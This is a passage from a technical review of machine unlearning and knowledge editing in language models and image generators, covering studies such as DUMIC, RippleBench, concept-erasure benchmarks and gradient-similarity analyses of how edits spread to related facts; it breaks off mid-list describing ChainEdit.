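1. Search. A program asks the model about the target's subject and follows the connections it finds towards the target's object. It also reads names from the model's internal states, because an answer can leave out things that the model connects with the subject.
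2. Select. A language model judges whether the facts on each path together imply the target. The program then drops any path with a fact that the model being unlearned doesn't know.
3. Sever. The program chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path. A fact costs more to remove if the model is more confident of it. An ordinary unlearning method then removes these facts along with the target.

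For example, suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. One path to this fact runs through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. Removing the fact with the lower confidence from each path breaks both while keeping the total confidence removed as small as possible. If the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, this means removing the fact about Ginny. If its confidence is 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.9 that she is Ginny's, it means removing the fact about Ron. The total confidence removed is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, and the model keeps one fact about each parent.

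Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 100 targets per model from the Harry Potter books. They chose the known facts with the most supporting paths. Their score ranges from 0, if the paths are as strong as before, to 1, if all of them are broken. A path counts as broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how much the model's confidence in the weakest fact has fallen.

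| Unlearning method | Qwen, targets only | Qwen, DUMIC | Gemma, targets only | Gemma, DUMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

DUMIC improved the score in all ten comparisons. But unlearning only the targets had already broken most of the paths on Qwen, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that such unlearning leaves the supporting knowledge intact. One likely reason is that the 100 targets are about the same group of characters, so removing one target can also remove a premise of another.

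Those results come from updating all of the model's weights. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a small add-on to Qwen with LoRA, unlearning only the targets scored between −0.64 and 0.11. A negative score means the model's confidence in the premises rose. DUMIC raised the scores to between −0.05 and 0.79. How a developer updates the weights can therefore affect the reach of unlearning as much as the choice of facts to remove does.

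Removing every identified supporting fact gave two perfect scores on Gemma, but in both cases the model also lost its ability to answer questions about neighbouring facts or solve reasoning problems, so the scores don't indicate precise forgetting.

DUMIC can only cut paths that its search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph the researchers built from the books. DUMIC's average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The score covers only the premises, so it doesn't measure how often the model would combine them to recover a target.

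### Why deletion runs the opposite way from editing

Wang and colleagues point out that tests of edits check the consequences of a changed fact, while deep unlearning has to find the premises that imply a fact. In a concept hierarchy, this often means looking down for consequences and up for premises. For example, a test of an edit to "birds fly" should check whether the change reaches sparrows. To delete "sparrows fly", a developer has to look up to "birds fly" and "sparrows are birds", which together imply it.

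Removing either premise also blocks inferences worth keeping. Without "birds fly", the model can no longer infer that robins fly, and without "sparrows are birds", it can no longer infer that sparrows have feathers. If the rules are defaults, a defeater can block the inference for sparrows and leave both premises in place. Wu and colleagues' definition doesn't include this option, because their rules have no exceptions and the only way to stop a deduction is to remove a fact.

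Their recall and accuracy scores count only lost facts, so they would also miss new false conclusions. For example, deleting the exception "squids have no shell" could bring back the default, and the model would then answer that squids have a shell.

Someone could still guess a deleted general statement, such as "Birds fly", from the facts that sparrows, robins and eagles fly, even if it doesn't follow from anything above it in the hierarchy. The definition allows those facts to stay because the guess is a generalisation, not a deduction. They may still need removing if the developer wants to delete everything the model knows about a concept. The target then includes its subconcepts, so unlearning has to reach down the hierarchy as well as up.

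Some edits also require a backward step, because the model has to give up a belief that implied the old answer.

### Removing everything about one entity

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) note in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* that deletion requests often name a person or an event, and that the developer may not have the sentences from which the model learned about it. They therefore define the target as the part of a graph made up of an entity and all the facts that directly involve it.

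Under their definition, a prompt and the model's answer must not together state one of these facts unless the prompt already stated it. If the target is Harry Potter, the model shouldn't answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, a requirement Yamashita and colleagues call node unlearning. It also shouldn't name Hogwarts when asked where Harry Potter studied, which they call edge unlearning.

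Their method has the model supply its own forget set. The model lists facts about the target as triples, and the original model checks them. Because the model generates a new list in each round of training, the method can catch facts that earlier rounds missed. It also unlearns longer descriptions of the target, which the original model writes before training starts.

In tests on 30 real people, unlearning both the triples and the descriptions in the forget set reduced Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to 0% accuracy at naming the person from clues and at giving the person's attributes. With the triples alone, Mistral still named the person 80% of the time but gave their attributes only 24% of the time. The descriptions alone reduced both figures to zero, but damaged the model's knowledge of other people much more.

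The lists of triples covered only 38% of the facts that Mistral had known about each person, yet Mistral failed every test question about them. Forgetting therefore probably spread from the listed facts to others about the same person, although the descriptions may have covered some of the unlisted facts. Asking about one type of relation at a time raised coverage to 88%.

Yamashita and colleagues test only facts one link away from the target, so they don't measure whether someone could deduce a deleted fact from facts about other people. The same limit would matter for a general concept such as "bird". The graph would include "a penguin is a bird" but not "a penguin has feathers", which doesn't mention birds. A model could therefore meet the definition and keep most of what it knew about penguins.

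### The order of earlier training

The same unlearning method can spread beyond its target to different extents in models that have learned the same material. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They trained it in six different orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two compliant answers.

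In two of the six orders, the other compliant answer also became less likely than the refusal. In the remaining four, the model lost only the targeted wording. Yu and colleagues call the first outcome deep forgetting, but they mean that it reached a paraphrase, not the premises of a fact. Reaching a paraphrase should be easier than reaching premises, so a method that does so in only some models can't be relied on to reach premises or subconcepts.

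They explain the effect of order with a simple linear model. If two copies learn the same data in different orders, their weights differ by some amount Δθ₀. After t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

Δθₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δθ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the step size. The part of the difference that lies in directions used by the forget set grows at every step, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. At most one of them can then match a model that never saw the forget set. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, and language models are not linear, so the six training orders are the more direct evidence about depth.

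Larger experiments tested three unlearning methods on five Llama and Qwen models. In 13 of the 15 combinations, forgetting was slowest when the model had only just learned the material. Wu and colleagues taught their models the family facts immediately before unlearning them, so their results may differ from those for facts that a model learned long before. DUMIC's targets were mostly facts learned long before, because Qwen and Gemma had already learned the content of the Harry Potter books.

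### From general concepts to subconcepts in image generators

Researchers have more directly tested whether unlearning a concept also removes its subconcepts in image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures. Unlearning in these programs is usually called concept erasure, and it aims to stop them from drawing something. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They erased a general concept such as "vehicle", then asked for subconcepts such as "car" and more specific versions like "red car". They used an image classifier to check whether the pictures still contained a vehicle.

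The table shows how often the erased concept appeared when the prompt named one of its subconcepts. The last column gives the range over the six methods.

| Erased concept | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Outdoor | 91% | 89–93% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88–91% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
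| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79–81% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

Saha and colleagues report that the rate was between 80% and 100% for eight of the eleven concepts. In their detailed results, all six methods stayed above 80% for seven concepts, while results for accessories and electronics fell on both sides of 80%. The comparison with the original program is more useful, because it shows that erasing the general concept had almost no effect on its subconcepts for vehicles, animals, food and furniture. Labels such as "indoor" and "outdoor" are less informative, because few people would call a bench a kind of "outdoor".

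Erasure reached much further when the prompt contained the erased word. After the researchers erased objects such as cars, prompts for the object and its variants, such as "small red car", produced it 23% to 35% of the time, down from about 92%. The methods may have tied the erasure to the word more than to the category, since "small red car" contains the word "car" but "car" doesn't contain the word "vehicle".

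Listing the narrower concepts helped, provided the researchers erased them one at a time. When they erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once, the program still drew couches. Erasing them one by one worked better for every method.

Erasing a more specific concept reached further down the hierarchy in EraseBench, a test introduced in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025). The test erases ten kinds of animal, including dogs, bears and spiders, and then asks for what the paper calls paraphrases. Many of these are subconcepts, such as beagle and poodle for "dog" or tarantula for "spider", but others are young animals or descriptions. The next table shows how often the program still drew them recognisably.

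| Method | Erased concept | Its "paraphrases" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 90% |
| UCE | 42% | 68% |
| ESD | 25% | 51% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9% | 39% |
| MACE | 16% | 38% |
| Receler | 8% | 20% |

With every method, the narrower concepts survived more often on average than the erased one, but survival varied widely between subconcepts. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", the model still drew cats 19% of the time, tabbies 19%, British shorthairs 37% and kittens 87%. Despite its name, the separate "subset-superset" part of EraseBench tests siblings, such as guppies after goldfish are erased.

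Saha and colleagues tested four of the same methods and found that animals still appeared in 90% to 95% of the pictures after the methods erased "animal". Erasing "dog" seems to reach poodles much better than erasing "animal" reaches dogs. This could be because dogs look alike, whereas animals have no common shape for a method to suppress. But the two tests use different prompts and labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

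In *DYME*, Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) built a third test, ErasureBench-H, around requests to remove copyrighted characters. Its hierarchy runs from brands to series to individual characters, and a single target can include up to 62 characters. A picture counts as a failure if it contains any of the target's characters. The table shows the failure rates when the target was a whole brand.

| Method | Small brands | Large brands |
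|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 92% |
| MACE | 13% | 5% |
| SalUn | 38% | 49% |
| SPM | 43% | 61% |
| DYME | 7% | 51% |

For three of the four methods, more of the target survived when the brand was larger. MACE appears to be an exception, but its figure is low partly because it also stopped the program from drawing most characters of other brands. DYME, Liu and colleagues' own method, trains a separate add-on for each concept and combines the ones needed for each request. To remove a brand, it combines the add-ons for that brand's characters. Its results therefore show how many listed subconcepts a method can remove together, not whether erasing a brand also removes characters that nobody listed.

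### How far do the image results apply to text?

There is some reason to expect the same pattern in language models. UCE uses a formula related to MEMIT's and changes how the image generator responds to the internal representation of the erased word. "Vehicle" and "car" have different representations, just as "bird" and "sparrow" have different keys, so changing the general term could miss the narrower one in either kind of model.

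The percentages are less likely to carry over. The main results come from an early version of Stable Diffusion, which doesn't reason about its prompts. Recent language models can reliably apply the relation between a category and its members when the prompt states it. That ability could help unlearning spread to subconcepts, but it could also help a model reconstruct what it was supposed to forget. An image generator has no equivalent of the family example, in which someone combines two answers to get a third.

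The target is also clearer for image generators than for language models. A picture of a car is a picture of a vehicle, so a program that still draws cars has not stopped drawing vehicles. Telling a language model to forget vehicles could mean removing only general facts, such as what vehicles are for, or removing everything it knows about cars, buses and bicycles. Testers need to know which of these the developer means before they can count an answer about cars as a failure.

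## How much related knowledge does unlearning damage?

Stronger unlearning can remove more of the facts that imply a target, but it also erases more of what the developer wanted to keep. Average scores can hide this damage, so *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy on thousands of topics, ordered by how closely each is related to what the model should have forgotten.

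### How RippleBench measures spread

Rinberg and colleagues treat a concept as a set of facts and define three quantities:

- The knowledge-delta of a concept c is Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c), where θ is the original model, θ′ is the unlearned one, and U is the share of questions about c that a model answers correctly. If accuracy on rhinoviruses falls from 70% to 60%, the knowledge-delta is 10 points.
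- Semantic distance is a number, zero or more, for how far a concept is from the target.
- The ripple curve R(x) is the average knowledge-delta of all concepts at distance x.

They applied these definitions to WMDP's questions on hazardous biology, in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each of the 1,273 questions and names the Wikipedia topic it tests. This produces 584 seed topics.
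2. A search program represents every Wikipedia article as a vector and lists the 1,000 articles closest to each seed topic. An article's rank on the list is its distance.
3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The researchers put the questions to the original and unlearned models.

The finished test has 352,961 different questions. For the seed topic "Influenza B virus", the top ten articles include influenza A virus, those ranked 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, and those ranked 250 to 500 include herd immunity. Most articles beyond rank 500 are unrelated, such as one on the database program Berkeley DB.

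The researchers also paid 61 online workers to check the pipeline, using the easier biology questions and a second set on school subjects. When one topic came from the first ten ranks and another from much further down, the workers picked the higher-ranked one as more closely related 85% to 97% of the time. When both topics were far down the list, the workers did no better than chance, so only large differences in rank are meaningful. Workers who saw the extracted facts answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% to 48% for those who didn't, so the questions depend on the facts. Some questions may still be faulty, since workers who saw the facts missed about a quarter of them.

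### What the ripple curves look like

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Accuracy fell most near the targeted topics and mostly recovered with distance from them, but every method also reduced accuracy somewhat on distant topics. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, caused the largest losses on both near and distant topics. Representation Rerouting and PB&J, which redirect or remove parts of the model's internal states, left accuracy on distant topics almost unchanged.

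The researchers also tested ELM on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, and RMU on Zephyr. Each method's curve had nearly the same shape and size as on Llama, so they concluded that the curve depends mainly on the method. But they compared only two of the eight methods, and tested RMU on only two model families. The curve also depends on when training stops. With ELM, accuracy near the target dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, while with RMU it kept falling.

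The effect of unlearning can also depend on the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 methods to four models and measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of each model's predictions to its weights, separately for hazardous, related and general text. RMU barely changed this sensitivity in Qwen3 32B for any type of text, but clearly changed it in the Llama models and Zephyr. A method that changes almost nothing should have a flat ripple curve, so RMU's curve probably differs between models. RMU's settings might have been too weak for Qwen.

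RippleBench's curves are harder to interpret partly because each question appears at nearly eight different distances on average, since an article can be on the lists of many seed topics. Mumps virus is sixth on the list for one seed topic about viruses, and could be hundreds of ranks down the list for another about toxins. The models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, so any damage to knowledge of mumps counts at both distances. Some of the damage to "distant" topics may therefore be damage to topics close to another seed topic. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would show how much of it is.

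Second, the correct answer is C for 44% of the questions and B for 38%, but A for only 10% and D for 8%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the knowledge-delta, because both models answer the same questions. The imbalance could still matter if unlearning changes which letter a model tends to choose when guessing. A model that guessed every answer would score 44% by always choosing C, but only 10% by always choosing A.

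### Missing the concept and damaging distant topics

The unlearned models did badly on the original WMDP questions but much better on questions about the closest Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them.

Part of the gap may come from the questions. WMDP tests specialist knowledge, while the new questions test facts from an encyclopedia, which may be easier for a model both before and after unlearning. The researchers think they have ruled out this kind of explanation because the workers found no decline in question quality with distance, but that check didn't compare the new questions with WMDP's. Unlearning also shouldn't affect some of the closest articles at all. The first article listed for Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.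 The gap was smaller when the researchers plotted accuracy against the similarity of the articles' vectors instead of their rank.

If the gap is real, the same method can both under-propagate and over-propagate. Unlearning lowers a model's performance on the text in the forget set, and it affects other questions to the extent that the model processes them similarly. The model may still answer a question about the target if it uses different words or asks about a different fact, and may do worse on unrelated questions that share technical vocabulary or a writing style with the forget set. Distance between Wikipedia articles doesn't directly measure this overlap, so the model may stay accurate on some close topics while losing accuracy on distant ones.

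A small drop in accuracy on distant topics adds up because there are many of them. RippleBench has about 2,700 questions at each rank, counting repeats. A drop of one percentage point over ranks 500 to 998 would mean about 13,500 more wrong answers, the same number as a 50-point drop over the first ten ranks.

Ataee and Triantafillou measured accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on three related subjects from the general exam MMLU: virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, so a fall from 60% to 45% would be a 25% drop.

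| Method | Hazardous questions | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 28% |
| Adaptive RMU | 54% | 49% |
| NPO | 29% | 16% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 59% |

RMU was the most selective of these methods, but it still cut the model's accuracy on related subjects by more than a quarter. NPO did less damage to knowledge of those subjects but also removed less hazardous knowledge. The two gradient methods lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance and severely damaged its general knowledge.

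### Comparing the damage with a retrained model

Some loss of accuracy after unlearning can be correct, because even a model trained from scratch without the deleted data would probably do worse on similar examples. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses such a retrained model as its reference. Retraining is feasible for the small image classifiers in that study, but usually too expensive for a large language model.

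Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They deleted 50% or 90% of the training pictures of couches, then sorted the other pictures into groups by how similar their internal representations were to the average deleted couch. For each group B, they measured

Δ_acc(B) = (retrained model's accuracy on B) − (unlearned model's accuracy on B)

A value of zero means unlearning did no more damage than leaving the pictures out of training would have. The differences were largest in the groups most similar to the deleted pictures, both for training pictures that should have been kept and for new test pictures.

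The next table shows accuracy on the remaining training pictures for four of the six existing methods in the study and for Dolgova and Stich's own method.

| Method | All classes, half the couches deleted | Couches, half deleted | Couches, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 32.4% |
| Influence Unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 17.6% |
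| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures | 94.1% | 95.2% | 92.0% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 75.6% |

Influence Unlearning estimates how the deleted pictures affected the weights and reverses that effect. When it was used to remove half the couch pictures, the model misclassified a quarter of the remaining ones. The method's score in the first column is still almost perfect because it is an average over 49,750 remaining pictures, only 250 of which show couches. In another experiment, the same method reduced accuracy on the remaining oak tree pictures to zero.

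Among the existing methods, fine-tuning best preserved recognition of the remaining couches, but it also removed the least knowledge of the deleted ones. With half the couches deleted, the fine-tuned model still recognised 79% of the deleted ones, compared with 47% for the retrained model.

Dolgova and Stich also proved why the damage concentrates near the deleted data in a simple case. Suppose a linear model uses gradient ascent to forget one example, x_f. The expected extra squared error on another example, x_q, compared with retraining, is approximately

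c · σ² · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

where σ² is the noise in the data, c depends on x_f and on how long and how strongly the model unlearns, and ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures the overlap between the two examples. An example with half the overlap therefore gets a quarter of the extra error. In a related model that unlearns with random labels, further training on all the retained data repairs the answers on those data but not on new examples near the deleted ones.

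The paper's own method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small "teacher" model on the 1,000 remaining pictures closest to the deleted ones. The main model then learns to classify the deleted pictures as the teacher does, instead of learning random labels for them. When half the couch pictures were deleted, this method came closer to the retrained model than any existing method did, both on couches and overall. On apples and roads, another method was slightly closer for the affected class.

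The deleted pictures in each experiment all came from one class, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to other kinds of model. However, several studies have found a similar proximity effect in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that answers change more for retained examples whose internal representations are closer to the forget set. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of correct answers after unlearning differed by about 10 points between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar.

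In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested 100 forget sets drawn from ten subject areas of Wikipedia. After unlearning by gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget sets, 3.6 points on other texts from the same area and 2.9 points on texts from other areas. Accuracy therefore fell much less outside the forget sets, but it made little difference whether a text came from the same subject area.

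Su and colleagues could also partly predict the damage before unlearning. Their programs explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in damage in a subject area that wasn't used to develop them. The most useful predictors were comparisons between the forget set and the test texts, including their similarity in meaning, length and vocabulary.

### What distance can't show

A retrained model provides a standard for which answers should change. RippleBench has no such standard, and Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't specify an ideal curve. They expect only a large drop near the target and a small one far away. They acknowledge that their search finds topics that occur in similar contexts, not topics with a causal or logical connection.

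The list for "Influenza B virus" shows how loosely rank follows the hierarchy.

| Article | Rank | Relation to influenza B virus |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza A virus | 0–10 | A sibling, another kind of influenza virus |
| H3N2 | 0–10 | A kind of influenza A virus |
| Neuraminidase | 10–50 | One of its proteins |
| Viral pneumonia | 10–50 | An illness it can cause |
| Rhinovirus | 50–100 | A much more distant relative |
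| Orthornavirae | 100–250 | A broad group that includes it |
| Positive-strand RNA virus | 100–250 | A group that doesn't include it |

Rhinovirus ranks closer than a group that contains influenza B, and that group ranks in the same range as one that excludes influenza B. The right outcome also depends on what the developer wants to delete, but the ranks are the same either way. Knowledge of influenza A should stay if the target is influenza B alone, but it should go, along with knowledge of H3N2, if the target is influenza viruses in general.

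A correct method and an incorrect one can have the same ripple curve. Suppose half the questions at some rank are about subconcepts that the model should forget, and half are about siblings that it should remember. The correct method lowers accuracy by 40 points on the subconcepts only, and the incorrect one lowers it by 40 points on the siblings only. Both have an average drop of 20 points at that rank.

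RippleBench can use other measures of distance, such as the number of links between two concepts in a knowledge graph, but this wouldn't solve the problem. A subconcept and a broader concept can both be one link from the target, and a sibling and a subconcept of a subconcept are both two links away. The test would also need to record whether each link goes up or down.

Some evidence suggests that the damage doesn't follow the relations that matter to people. *PrivUn* (2026) found that the side effects of removing personal information did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) separates questions about a forgotten person's direct associates, questions about people linked only by period or field, and questions with similar wording. It cites an earlier finding that questions with similar wording are affected most. For instance, forgetting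 when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born could disturb the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?"

### Sorting questions by their relation to the target

A better test could keep RippleBench's search, which finds associations that no hierarchy contains. It could also label how each question relates to the knowledge a developer wants the model to forget, such as everything about cephalopods.

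| Relation to "cephalopod" | Example question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept in other words | Which class of molluscs includes squid? | Forgotten |
| Subconcept | How many arms does an octopus have? | Forgotten |
| Broader concept | Do molluscs normally have a mantle? | Kept |
| Sibling | Do snails have shells? | Kept |
| Similar wording only | How many legs does a spider have? | Kept |
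| Chance association | Who wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, which features giant squid? | Kept |

The expected results depend on what the developer wants to delete. If the developer wants to delete only the statement that cephalopods normally have no shell, the model should still know how many arms an octopus has.

Wikidata and biological classifications could supply many of the labels. A language model could suggest the rest, and a person would need to check them, since Wikidata often changes how it classifies things. Testers could then draw a separate curve for each relation r:

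R_r(x) = average knowledge-delta of concepts with relation r at distance x

These curves would show under-propagation and over-propagation separately. Comparing subconcepts with siblings at the same distance would also show whether unlearning spreads through the hierarchy or only to similar concepts.

If a developer deletes the fact that squid lack shells, the model may fall back on the default that molluscs have them. Accuracy alone would still miss this, because "I don't know" and "squid have shells" lower it by the same amount, so the test should record which answer the model gives. It should also include exceptions that ought to survive, such as the nautilus, which has an external shell unlike other living cephalopods.

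## Why do changes miss some concepts and spill onto others, and what helps?

An edit to "birds fly" changes weights that the model also uses for many other facts. The change spreads to some of those facts depending on how the model uses the weights, which may not match how the concepts are related. Researchers have looked for measurements that predict where a change will spread. They have also tried several ways to direct the spread, most of which need a list of facts that should change or of facts that should stay the same.

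### Similar gradients

During training, a program computes a gradient for each example. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of an answer. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that two facts change together when their gradients point in similar directions. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, they measure this as

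GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

where q is a question, a is its original answer and ∇P is the gradient of that answer's probability. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for "birds fly" is (3, 4). An edit makes this statement less probable by subtracting a hundredth of its gradient from the weights, which changes them by (−0.03, −0.04). To estimate the effect on another fact, we multiply each weight's change by the matching number in that fact's gradient and add the results. The gradients in the table are invented.

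| Fact | Gradient | Similarity to "birds fly" | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | (3, 4) | 1 | −0.25 |
| Sparrows fly | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Aeroplanes fly | (5, 0) | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Sparrows have feathers | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The edit correctly affects sparrows and not their feathers, but it also spills onto aeroplanes. Dolgova and Stich's formula for linear models fits this account, because the gradient of a linear model's prediction with respect to its weights is the example itself. The overlap between examples in their formula is therefore also an overlap between gradients.

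The calculation covers only the loss of the old answer. In Qin and colleagues' main example, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Making "English" a less likely answer to a question about DiCaprio's language doesn't necessarily make "Arabic" more likely.

The researchers tested this idea by using ROME and MEMIT to make edits from RippleEdits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. On the four criteria for answers that should change, edits spread better to facts whose gradients were more similar to the edited fact's, with correlations of up to 0.85. The two criteria for answers that should stay the same showed no significant correlation. The results fell into two clusters, which the researchers think are successful and failed edits. If so, part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters, and gradient similarity may be a weaker predictor among the successful edits.

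Some failures show that high gradient similarity can also be harmful. After the DiCaprio edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" too, because they handled the negated sentence much like the original. The negated sentence and the edited fact had very similar gradients. The paper's abstract links the failures to low similarity, which doesn't explain this case but does fit a test with Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English. In that test, edits in one language rarely carried over to the other, and the gradient similarities were close to zero.

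The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

Trouble with negation could matter for exceptions, since people often state exceptions as negations, such as "penguins do not fly". But Qin and colleagues tested only negations of the edited fact. They also acknowledge that the correlation they found does not establish a cause.

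### Internal states and logical relations

*PrivUn* compared three possible predictors of how unlearning spreads. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and e-mails from the energy company Enron, then made it unlearn some of the personal details in the e-mails. They measured how far the probability of each of the other personal details fell.

The correlation between this drop and the similarity of the gradients was 0.73 with gradient ascent and 0.55 with NPO. Gradient similarity was measured as a dot product, so larger gradients counted for more. Similarity between the model's internal states predicted forgetting less well, with a correlation of at most 0.36, and only in the deeper layers. A person's position in the network of senders and recipients was almost uncorrelated with forgetting (−0.05).

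Forgetting spread almost completely on direct questions. Before unlearning, the model gave the right personal detail 14.5% of the time. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the records, it was right 0.5% of the time for those records and 0.4% for the rest. Each question asked for one kind of detail about one person, and all used the same wording, which may be why forgetting spread so easily. The result shows that a change can spread between facts with no logical connection, but facts about birds and sparrows are logically connected and differ more in wording.

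*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared logical and internal distance for edits to GPT-2 XL. It used about 30,000 facts from a knowledge graph and measured how much each edit raised the model's perplexity on the other facts, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability. Facts close to the edit in the graph were not consistently affected more than distant ones.

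The researchers concluded that closeness in the model's internal space predicts which facts an edit will disturb better than closeness in the graph does, but their results are mixed. After 200 MEMIT edits to closely connected facts, perplexity rose by 1.2 for the nearest facts in the internal space and fell by 0.7 for the nearest in the graph. After 50 such edits with ROME, it rose by 82 for the nearest facts in the internal space and by 99 for the nearest in the graph. By then, ROME had damaged the model so widely that neither kind of distance predicted much about which facts were affected.

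One remedy is to find the facts whose perplexity changed most and train the model on them again. Retraining on five facts per edit reduced side effects by about 55% compared with the best existing method, by the study's own measure. Retraining on ten worked slightly less well.

This method treats every change beyond the edited fact as damage. After the edit "birds do not fly", "sparrows fly" would probably be among the most affected facts, and the method would then teach the model again that sparrows fly.

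There is also a mathematical reason to expect some spill onto facts with similar internal states. *GONE* gives a lower bound on how far a neighbour's state must move. If unlearning moves the target's state by Δz_i, the state of a neighbour j moves by at least

‖Δz_j‖ ≥ ‖Δz_i‖ − L · ‖z_j − z_i‖ · ‖Δθ‖

where ‖z_j − z_i‖ is the distance between the two states, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the weight change and L limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary between nearby states. Suppose the target moves by 1 and L · ‖Δθ‖ is 2. A neighbour at a distance of 0.2 must then move by at least 0.6, while one at a distance of 0.5 or more might not move at all. The bound is approximate and concerns internal states. A state can move without changing the model's answer, so further training can still protect the answers about close neighbours.

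### General rules and instances in different layers

An edit may also miss related facts because it changes the wrong layers. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule has a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. One edit changes the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b), so the result for 16 and 9 should change from 12 to 5.

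They looked for where a model stores each form by adding noise to the name of the rule and restoring one internal state at a time. Meng and colleagues had used the same method for single facts. The table shows the layers where restoring the state helped most.

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

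MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, so it mostly misses the layers that matter for instances. DMLE, a version of MEMIT, makes one change to the early layers for the formula and description and another to the middle layers for the instance. On Qwen2 7B, DMLE raised the score for applying the rule to numbers from MEMIT's 40% to 65%, and the score for consistency between formula, description and instance from 20% to 88%.

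Much of that improvement comes from DMLE receiving all three forms of each edit, while MEMIT seems to have received only one. A MEMIT-style method that received all three forms but edited the usual layers already scored 51% and 83%. The choice of layers therefore accounts for about half of the gain on instances and very little of the gain in consistency.

These instances are worked calculations, so they may not be stored like members of a category. "Sparrows fly" is itself a general statement and could be stored in the same layers as "birds fly". The method also edits an instance directly instead of leaving the model to infer it from the rule.

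### Generating the implied edits

If a change doesn't spread by itself, a program can work out the consequences and edit them as well. *ChainEdit* does this in four steps:

1. A program searches Wikidata for relations that often occur together. For example, people are often citizens of the country where they were born.
2. A language model rates each possible rule, and the program keeps those rated "true" or "usually true".
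3. When an edit matches a rule, the program asks the model for any missing fact and writes the implied edit.
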